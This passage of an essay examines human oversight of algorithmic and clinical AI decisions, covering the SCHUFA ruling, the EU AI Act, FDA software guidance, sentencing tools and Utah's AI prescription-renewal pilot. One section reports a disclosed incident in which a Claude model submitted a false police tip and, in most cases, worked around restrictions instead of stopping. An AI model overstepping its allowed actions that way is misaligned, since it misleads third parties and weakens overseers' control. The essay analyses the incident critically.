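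The word "solely" seems to exclude most tools in hospitals and courts, because a clinician or judge makes the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that exclusion in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores estimate whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to show her its data and erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets and said that its clients made the decisions.

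The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached it.

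Whether Article 22 covers a score therefore depends on how people use it, and the court set no percentage threshold. Kenya's clinical officers and Virginia's judges often disregarded their tools' advice, so neither group seems to have drawn strongly on it. The answer might differ for employees who were required to keep patients' stays close to a prediction, as the plaintiffs allege happened with nH Predict.

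A better way to apply the test would be to compare applicants just above and below the cut-off, as Stevenson and Doleac did with defendants, rather than count how often a bank agrees with the score. The test also has the awkward effect of giving applicants more rights when a bank follows the score closely than when its staff often depart from it, even if those departures make the decisions worse.

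### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires oversight even when a person makes the decision. *Article 14* (European Commission, as amended in July 2026) requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. High-risk systems include tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law, and many medical devices that contain AI.

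The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their freedom.

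None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. The regulation that delayed them took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

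Article 14 may not apply to medical devices at all. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that the amendments kept these devices in the high-risk category, but that in December 2025 the Commission had proposed to make the EU's device laws the main framework for them. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that under this proposal, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to medical devices unless the Commission reinstated some of them.

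Article 14 describes what an overseer must be able to do but sets no standard for how many errors the overseer must catch. Participants in the German heart-sound experiment were free to reject every recommendation but accepted many wrong ones. A regulator could read the article's word "effectively" as requiring evidence that overseers catch mistakes, but a company could argue that clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a stop button are enough.

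### Software that a doctor could check

In the United States, the possibility of human review helps determine whether the FDA regulates clinical decision support software. In 2016, Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device, in the law that the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. To qualify, the software must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software meeting these criteria is "non-device" software, exempt from device regulation.

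The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, non-device software previously had to offer a list of options, but the FDA will now also tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency remains stricter about urgent decisions, reasoning that a professional may not have the chance to review the basis for the software's output. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not made clear which decisions count as time-critical. A sepsis alert would probably fall into that category.

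This test depends on what the developer intends and what the professional could do. A clinical officer who sees six patients an hour may never open the reasons, even when they are available on the screen. The exception for urgent decisions reflects people's need for time to review advice, but it seems to concern the patient's condition more than the clinician's workload.

### Sentencing scores and insurance denials

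In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use a COMPAS score at sentencing even though the company that sold the tool kept its calculation secret. Eric Loomis argued that this secrecy prevented him from challenging the score. The court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It required each score to come with written warnings about the tool, and told judges to give other reasons that independently supported the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

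*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) calls this reasoning circular. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to show it to the judge if it may not change any. The contradiction is not quite complete, because a judge may have good independent reasons for any sentence between, for example, four and six years, and a score could move the sentence within that range. But the safeguard would then be weak, because the judge's written reasons would support either four years or six, and nobody could tell from them that the score had added two years.

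Several US states have applied a similar idea to health insurance. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's software must also consider the patient's history and circumstances, not only group data. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

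These state laws leave out many patients because federal law largely displaces them for Medicare Advantage plans, the kind in the nH Predict case, and for health plans that employers fund themselves. Medicare Advantage has its own federal rule, which requires a physician or other professional with suitable expertise to review denials made on medical grounds.

A doctor can sign off on a decision without considering the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 payment requests that a program had flagged for a mismatch between the diagnosis and the test or treatment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the average is right, a law that merely required a doctor to make the decision would have changed nothing. Arizona's wording is better because a regulator could use time records to show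 that nobody had reviewed the file. But it would be much harder to prove that a doctor who spent five minutes on a case had not thought independently.

### Why Green thinks these rules backfire

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that research gives little reason to expect any of these approaches to protect the people affected.

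An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve the output without thinking. When officials do use their discretion, they tend to override the output in the wrong cases, as probation officers did with risk categories. Under rules on meaningful human input, the reviewer should generally have authority to disagree, understand the tool and consider all the relevant information. But many officials already have that authority, and Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. London police officers who were supposed to check a live facial recognition system judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

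Human review is difficult partly because agencies often adopt a tool that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions. A reviewer who overrides ten of them at random will, on average, reverse nine correct decisions and fix one wrong one, which leaves 82 correct. To improve on the tool, the reviewer must be right in more than half of their overrides, which means picking out cases where the tool is usually wrong, even though it is wrong in only one case in ten overall.

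European and British guidance could make this problem worse. Green notes that regulators may treat a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the tool too often. A reviewer with a very accurate tool might then override some correct recommendations to prove that the review is real.

Green's second objection is that promising human review makes it easier to adopt a bad tool and blame somebody else when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had not chosen the system, though they may well have deserved criticism.

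The Austrian employment service has likewise praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive, but told critics it was only a "second opinion". Such examples cannot show how often agencies would have rejected a tool without the promise of human review. *Loomis* comes closest to showing that a tool would have been rejected without it, because the court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness and allowed it on the condition that judges kept their discretion.

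### Errors that a reviewer can and cannot see

Some reviewers do correct errors, so Green's first objection does not apply everywhere. One of his sources is a study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool helps child welfare staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault sometimes caused the tool to display the wrong score, and staff were less likely to follow these scores than correct ones. They also had the caller's allegations and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit. In the randomised bail trial, judges made fewer mistakes than they would have by following every recommendation.

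Other errors are invisible in a single case. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) gives an algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients as one of several examples of unclear responsibility for clinical AI. The tool, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed in 2019, selected patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Doctors made the final choice for many patients but corrected only a small part of the disparity. An analyst comparing thousands of records could find the pattern, but a doctor looking at one low score could not.

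### What else a reviewer might be for

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human should do. Correcting errors is only one of the nine roles they distinguish. A person may also keep a service running when the system fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the person affected or take responsibility. The remaining roles are to slow the process down, help others use the system, stand in as a sign of human values or keep a job.

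These roles need different working conditions. Someone who explains a decision to a patient needs to understand it and have time to talk, but may not need to predict better than the tool. An insurance doctor whose role is to slow down denials would fail at it if they became very efficient. Someone who is there mainly to take the blame protects the organisation but may do nothing for the patient.

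Green's evidence is mostly about correcting errors, so it does not show that human review is useless for explanation or appeal. The woman in the SCHUFA case wanted an explanation and the removal of data she thought was wrong. The judgment helps people like her even if a human lender would predict repayment no better than the score.

Appeals can also work for those who use them. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found that patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals to approve care in advance under Medicare Advantage plans in 2023. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. The figures cover decisions made with and without AI, and the refusals that weren't appealed were probably wrong less often. Still, the figures support Green's complaint that a right to review after the decision leaves the burden of seeking it on people who may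 not know about it or be well enough to use it.

### Could a machine's decision be enough?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq concludes that no general right to a human decision can be justified by accuracy, the chance to take part and hear reasons, individual treatment or harm to others. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. This right would address unfair procedure, invasion of privacy and discrimination by improving the machine rather than adding a person.

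The argument is persuasive where humans decide poorly. A defendant in Houston, whose bail may depend on which magistrate hears the case, has little to gain from a right to a human decision.

Good calibration does not protect everyone, however. A tool can be well calibrated for a large group and still give one defendant the wrong score because a clerk entered another person's conviction in her file. She needs to see the file and have somebody correct it, but this does not require a human to make the bail decision. Huq's proposal could therefore work if it came with a good way to challenge the data. The case for having a human decide is stronger when the disputed fact, such as a threat in the courtroom, fits no field in the database, or when the decision involves mercy.

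### Justifying the tool before anyone uses it

Green proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify, test and monitor a tool as a whole. The agency would first have to write a report explaining why it should use the tool and giving evidence that any human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to review and approve the report before the agency could use the tool.

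In the first stage, the agency would check whether the use is so harmful that the government should ban it even if the tool were accurate. Green puts police facial recognition in this category. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. A tool would count as trustworthy if it had passed rigorous, transparent tests for that task, with stricter tests where mistakes would do more harm.

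| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mainly or only people, with the tool where rigorous research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy tool | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly or only people, with the tool where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Virginia's sentencing tool would probably belong in the top right cell, because it predicted reoffending only slightly better than chance and judges had to weigh much more than risk. Bail in New York would be closer to the left column, because the law there let judges consider only risk.

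If people are to work with the tool, Green wants experiments to show that the combination improves decisions. Researchers would first test members of the public, who are cheap and easy to recruit, and then the professionals who would use the tool. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff responded to the tool, for example by checking whether they overrode it more often for one racial group.

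For the second stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on its uses and effects, which the council discusses at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could use the procedure they already follow for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final version responds to the comments.

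Public review would make it harder for an agency's leaders to blame staff, because the leaders would have signed a document claiming that the staff could oversee the tool. But it might not produce a better tool. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission responded to public criticism by hiding the score from judges, who then ignored what was left. Voters may also approve a tool that mainly harms a minority.

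The evidence requirement may also leave worse decisions in place. Green's default in uncertain cases is to leave decisions to people, and agencies do not have to prove that people decide at least as well unaided. Virginia was imprisoning many low-risk people before it had a tool. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform the decision in other ways. Laboratory tests may also mislead in either direction. Clinicians at Penda Health left fewer red alerts unresolved after they received coaching, which a short experiment would not have included. A limited trial in real conditions, with a fixed end date, would often be more informative.

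Green designed the proposal for government, so it is not easily applied to a private hospital or insurer, which does not answer to a council. A hospital board could still ask for the same evidence before buying a tool, and a regulator or accrediting body could require the board to ask for it.

### Oversight after launch

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* describes what such a process could involve for heart disease tools. Before launch, a committee that includes clinicians and data specialists approves the tool's purpose, patient population, prohibited uses and monitoring measures. One named clinician is responsible for the service. The hospital keeps its own record of which version is running and reassesses the tool after a change in the software, equipment, patients or workflow.

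A tool has to be validated locally first, because its performance may differ from one hospital to another, as the Epic sepsis model's did. FDA authorisation does not replace local validation, and Lunde warns that it often gives devices entry to low- and middle-income countries where nobody has tested them on local patients. A hospital can test a new tool by running it for several weeks with its output hidden from staff and comparing its predictions with what happens to patients.

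Staff also need to record overrides and their reasons. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists override rates, calibration and performance in different groups of patients as things to monitor. A rising override rate could mean that the tool is getting worse, that staff have more work or that a new team distrusts the tool. Reviewers can find out which by looking at a random sample of cases, including some where staff agreed with the tool. The sample should include the tool's inputs, because some pretrial officers in Virginia changed the answers on the form, which would not appear as an override.

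Even a large decline in accuracy, often called drift, can take months to detect. Suppose a sepsis model catches 62% of cases, as the Epic model did in Boston, and then only 50%. A hospital would need about 130 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall by the usual statistical standard. If 3.3% of stays involve sepsis, that takes almost 4,000 stays, which might take a small hospital a year. It would benefit from pooling its data with other hospitals or watching for earlier signs, such as missing laboratory results or a sudden change in the number of alerts.

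A successful tool can also appear to get worse. If an alert prompts a nurse to act early enough to prevent organ failure, the patient will not meet the model's definition of sepsis and the alert will count as false. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on particular monitoring methods as sparse and varied, so hospitals have little guidance on which method handles such problems best.

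It is unclear how many hospitals do this work. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) cites a review of 12 studies, nearly all of which had involved clinicians in development and testing. The review found that none described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. The article does not give the review's title or authors, so readers cannot check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism.

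Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" goes further than that result. A paper about a tool's development may not mention a monitoring committee that exists. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample and none of the tools they describe had a mechanism, up to about a fifth of all deployments could still have one. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, is more cautious. It reports that oversight after deployment exists, but that published accounts describe it incompletely, hospitals apply it unevenly, and little of the evidence comes from tools in routine use.

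Monitoring protects patients only if someone can act on the results. A hospital should decide in advance what would make it recalibrate a tool, restrict it to certain patients or switch it off, and who can give the order at night or over a weekend. It also needs staff who can work without the tool. The Polish study suggested that endoscopists find fewer growths unaided after months of working with AI. If so, switching off a faulty tool could put patients at risk, and the hospital would have to plan for extra time or a second examiner.

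## Should governance treat technology as part of a social setting or as an actor?

A hospital that monitors its sepsis model and a city council that votes on surveillance software both govern how an organisation uses a tool. Many researchers think AI governance in general should work this way. They argue that a tool's effects depend on its setting, so rules should address the setting and the people who control it instead of treating the technology as an independent actor.

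The thesis contains three claims that are easy to confuse. The causal claim is that the same tool produces different results in different settings. The moral claim is that people and organisations, not the tool, deserve the blame for harm. The legal claim is that courts and legislatures should not treat a tool as a person, or as a professional with its own duties.

Causing harm, making decisions and being legally liable do not always go together. If a dog bites a visitor, the dog caused the wound but the owner pays for it. A company is a legal person that can owe damages, although human beings make its decisions. A maritime court can hear a claim against a ship without treating the ship as morally at fault. Proof that software caused a harm therefore does not settle who should be responsible for it. Rules on the software can still be useful when the setting also matters, just as governments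 restrict poisons even though their effects depend on how people use them.

### Coal mines and consultants

Research on sociotechnical systems began in British coal mines. In *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951), Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, asked why new machinery had disappointed. Miners had previously worked in small groups that did the whole job on their own short stretch of coal. With mechanical cutters and conveyors, managers opened one long face and split the work among three shifts, each with its own tasks. If one shift did its part badly, the next could not do its work, and no group of miners was responsible for the whole. Trist and Bamforth described men who blamed each other, stayed away from work and settled for low output.

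Trist's team later compared two long faces with similar machinery. On one, the miners shared all the tasks across shifts. They produced more than the miners on the other face, and their absence rate was less than half as high. Two faces are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that the machinery had not forced managers to divide the work as they did. Barley's study of two hospitals supports a similar conclusion about CT scanners.

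Wanda Orlikowski, who studies technology in organisations, argues that users partly determine what a technology is. In *Using Technology and Constituting Structures* (2000), she distinguishes the object from the "technology-in-practice", the pattern that people create by repeatedly using it in a certain way. One of her examples is Lotus Notes, software for sharing documents and discussions. At a consulting firm where staff had to bill their hours and competed for promotion, many consultants made little use of it. Support staff at a software company used the same product to record customers' problems and look up how colleagues had solved similar ones.

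A regulator who agreed with Trist and Bamforth would review the staffing plan together with the software, and would not accept "a radiologist checks every result" without knowing how many results each radiologist has to check. Orlikowski's work suggests a second visit after six months, because staff may never have worked the way the instructions describe. Such a visit would have shown Pennsylvania's officials early on that judges were ignoring their sentencing tool.

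### Errors from studying the tool alone

Computer scientists usually define a system by its inputs and outputs and leave out everything else. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues (2019) describe five errors that can follow. Designers may test whether a score is fair but ignore the judge who reads it, or use a tool in a setting it was not designed for. They may reduce fairness to a formula, though it also depends on procedure and on people's chance to object. They may overlook how the tool changes the behaviour and values of the organisation that uses it. Finally, they may assume that the best solution is technical.

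Under rules based on this paper, a court that wanted to use a bail instrument would have to show that both the instrument's scores and the court's release decisions were fair. Approval would lapse if the instrument were moved to another county. The court would also have to consider alternatives, such as helping defendants with transport to their hearings.

Raji and colleagues give the causal claim a formal version. They write *Z* for the change of policy that an organisation makes when it introduces a tool, including who sees the output, which cases it covers and what staff may do in response. Evaluators should then estimate:

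effect of introducing the tool = average outcome with the new policy − average outcome without it

An accurate prediction is enough to guide a decision only if people already know what the action will achieve. A forecast of rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella because umbrellas keep people dry. But a homelessness service cannot tell from a risk score whom its help would benefit most. Suppose that people in one group have a 60% chance of becoming homeless again without help and 55% with it, while people in another have a 40% chance without help and 15% with it. Helping 100 people in the first group would prevent five cases of homelessness, and helping 100 in the second would prevent 25. The service may still decide to put the neediest people first. Raji and colleagues want it to make that choice openly instead of inheriting it from a tool that someone else built.

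Liu and colleagues recommend comparing a tool with what the organisation would do without it, which may be to use a manual priority list or rely on a professional's discretion. They also note that building or buying a tool uses money that could pay for other changes. A regulator could therefore ask a hospital whether hiring another nurse would help patients more than adding another alert.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply similar reasoning to AI as a whole in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but only as organisations learned to use them. They expect people can keep control of AI, and they think the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model asked for a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but a spam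 filter can check who sent the email and to how many people.

They want regulators to collect information about incidents and strengthen defences in each sector. They oppose limiting powerful models to a few companies, because everyone would then depend on those companies' safeguards. Their advice about where to put defences is more convincing than their forecast of gradual adoption. Organisations may take years to reorganise around a tool that advises staff, but much less time to adopt one that does a whole task by itself.

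### Do objects take sides?

The political theorist Langdon Winner thought that explaining technology in social terms could lead people to overlook the objects themselves. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he discusses a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed. The machine cost more than $50,000 and paid off only on large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think anyone had plotted against small farmers, but even a considerate owner could not have made the machine suit a small field.

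Winner argued that some technologies go further and require a particular form of authority. His example was the atom bomb, which any country has to keep under a strict chain of command. The evidence for his most famous case is weaker. He wrote that low bridges on Long Island kept buses, and therefore many poor and Black people, away from a public beach. Bernward Joerges later objected that the law already banned buses from those roads.

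Clinical software that a company runs on its own servers resembles the harvester in one respect, because the company can change the advice for every patient with a single update, whichever hospital uses it. A regulator that took Winner's argument seriously would address this before hospitals came to depend on the product, perhaps by giving hospitals the right to test an update before it takes effect.

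The sociologist Bruno Latour went further than Winner. In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), he argues that anything that makes a difference to what happens is an actor. A speed bump, for example, is an actor because it slows drivers down much as a police officer would. In an earlier essay, he rejected both the slogan that guns kill people and the reply that people do, because a person holding a gun can do things that neither could do alone. His account fits the radiologists who counted the AI's evidence twice well. Their mistake arose when they combined the AI's estimate with their own, so attributing it to the AI or the radiologist alone would be misleading.

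However, Latour's argument is about causes. It gives regulators a reason to examine objects as closely as people, but it does not imply that an object such as a speed bump has intentions or should be liable for damages.

### Faults that travel with the model

Some harms recur almost wherever people use a model. The cost-predicting algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients would do so in any health system with the same gap in spending, and better staffing at one hospital would not remove the cause. Invented figures for harmful errors per 1,000 patients show when a regulator needs to know about the setting:

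| | Clinic with time to check | Rushed clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 4 | 14 |
| Tool B | 6 | 8 |
| Tool C | 20 | 30 |

Whether tool A or tool B is safer depends on how the clinic works, so a test in the unhurried clinic would lead the rushed one to buy the wrong tool. But a regulator can reject tool C without visiting either clinic.

Local monitoring also misses rare faults. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 uses, and a clinic uses it 2,000 times a year. The clinic would see about one such error every five years and would probably dismiss it as a fluke. Across 500 such clinics, there would be about 100 errors a year. Only someone who collected reports from all of them, such as the developer or a regulator, could see the pattern.

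### When software acts

The strongest objection to the thesis concerns software that carries out decisions itself. Raji and colleagues assume that a prediction affects people only through somebody's decision. But if the software sends the order, the output affects the patient without a professional deciding to act on it.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, describe a gradient with five levels. For a blood pressure drug, the levels might look like this:

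| Level | What the software might do |
|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Summarise the patient's past prescriptions |
| A1: advisory decision support | Recommend a renewal |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepare the renewal and wait for a clinician to approve it |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Send the renewal to the pharmacy if the patient meets fixed conditions |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Adjust the treatment over several months as new readings arrive |

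At A2, a clinician must give explicit, informed permission for each action before it takes effect. At A3, the software acts without case-by-case approval, within limits that people set in advance.

Each level describes one action in one workflow, so the same product can be at A1 in one clinic and A3 in another. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in clinical care, warns that a single label can hide important differences, such as who sets the goals and who can override the system. A system's level is also separate from its capability. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* points out that a very capable system has little authority if a clinician must approve everything it does.

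A2 differs from A3 only if the approval is real. Utah officials tried to define real approval in a draft law they published on 24 November 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an article in a physician's newsletter, explains that a licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it took effect. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or letting the output proceed unless somebody objected would not count. Neither would review by a clinician with too many outputs or too little time. The rapid sign-offs reported at Cigna would fail this test.

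### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through Doctronic, an AI service that charges $4. The state waived some of its licensing rules for the pilot. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title.

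The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The software checks for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If the answers meet its rules, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it refers the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or renew a controlled substance.

Under the agreement, physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients after it does. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The software moves from A2 to A3 at the 251st patient, without any change to its code. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) applies these thresholds to each group of medicines, which would delay the move. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that physicians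 were still reviewing every order in July, but that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon.

This supports the sociotechnical thesis, because a company and a state agency decided how much authority the software would have. But the objection is partly right, since the model's quality matters more once physician review ends. Suppose the software wrongly approves 20 of 1,000 renewals. If a physician catches 15 of them, five patients receive a drug they should not have. Without the physician, all 20 do, unless a pharmacist intervenes.

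People still exercise discretion in an automated system, but at different points. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state monopoly where rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns, which gave unusual power to the maintenance workers who could repair the machines. In Utah, much of the remaining discretion belongs to whoever writes the conditions for referral, and to pharmacists, who can send any AI renewal to a physician. A regulator should know who these people are and whether they have the information they need.

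The software may not be able to see laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who found no public evidence that it can, and who warn that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, requires blood tests for safe use. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to patients' health records and compared the pilot with the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because clinicians often renew without speaking to the patient, but many of them can at least open the record.

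The early results are not enough to tell whether the software is safe. From January to September, it completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, or roughly 2% if they reviewed about 600, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. Neither figure shows how often physicians would object to each other's renewals.

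The state also left out people who might have spotted problems. Perrone reports that members of the medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. Eleven of the 14 members later signed a letter of objection, dated 20 April, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

How much authority to delegate should depend partly on what happens when the software is wrong. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, propose this for AI that acts physically, such as surgical robots. They ask whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or treat its effects, and limit the damage. The answers would differ among the medicines on Utah's list. A patient can usually stop an unnecessary allergy tablet without lasting harm, but the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause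 fatal bleeding. Refusing to renew them can also be dangerous, because a patient who runs out may have a stroke. These drugs are good candidates for staying at A2.

*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) likewise proposes letting AI act alone on a defined subset of cases and assist clinicians with the rest. Utah controls first prescriptions more tightly than renewals. It has authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, but doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

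### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) is Anthropic's disclosure of unintended actions its models took on real websites during tests and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

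One can read this as a problem with the model's conduct. A tendency to work around restrictions could show up in any organisation that uses the model, so developers should test for it and train it out. An organisation told only to supervise its staff better would not know what to look for.

It was also an institutional failure. Anthropic had given the model access to live websites, and nobody noticed the tip for weeks. Better isolation could have prevented the submission, and better monitoring could have caught it sooner. The company later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which removes the opportunity but doesn't change the model's tendencies.

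Both readings can be right about the cause. The model might not have sent the tip if it had stopped at restrictions, and it could not have sent it without internet access. Responsibility for the delay is easier to assign, because detecting and reporting the incident was the company's job. Blaming the model would leave the delay unexplained.

### Licences and legal persons

The dispute over legal personhood is mostly about who would pay. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that the robots could be held responsible for damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. A robot without money cannot compensate anyone, and its maker could use the robot's legal status to avoid liability. Mandatory insurance could cover the compensation, but the law can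 require the maker to insure the robot without making the robot a legal person. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, before it let AI renew prescriptions.

Current proposals for clinical AI are less radical than they sound. The Cicero Institute, a US policy group, has written a model bill that would license AI services as health care providers, but the licence would go to a company, which is already a legal person. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) contrasts the bill with the American Medical Association's position that a licence should authorise a system only for a defined clinical function. The more important differences between the two concern safeguards. Under the Cicero bill, a company would automatically receive a provisional licence if the state did not decide within 90 days, and the physician it named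 as medical director would not be automatically liable for the AI's outputs.

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) compares this path to the one that nurse practitioners followed. The comparison is useful for supervised practice but not for what comes after it, because a software update can change a system's abilities overnight for every patient in the state, which does not happen with a nurse practitioner's skills. A licence for software would therefore have to specify the version and require new evidence after a major change.

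The choice between regulating a professional and regulating a product already matters in practice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts think the FDA should now oversee it. If state regulators and the FDA each assumed the other was responsible, neither would test the model.

### Rules for models and rules for deployers

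Regulators can combine the two approaches. Developers are best placed to find faults that recur in every setting, so rules on models should require developers to test for such faults, announce changes and warn all users when one user reports a problem. Rules on the organisations that deploy the tools should cover staffing, access to records and how much the software may do alone, because those organisations control all three. As a tool moves from A2 to A3, the evidence about the model needs to be stronger, because fewer people can correct its mistakes.

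The American Medical Association would divide liability in a similar way, according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Utah's draft is tougher on systems that act before a clinician reviews the case. Patients could bring malpractice claims against anyone who controls such a system, as they could against a health care provider, and joint and several liability would apply. Control would include the practical ability to disable the system, so a hospital might choose not to acquire an off switch to avoid liability. The state could prevent this by requiring one.

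The draft would also require hospitals to record, for every AI tool, which version is running, which patients it covers and who must be notified if it fails. Before using a predictive tool, hospitals would have to find out how it was built and how well it performs. But from 28 December 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose this information. A large hospital may be able to require it by contract, but a small one may have to either use a tool it cannot assess or go without.
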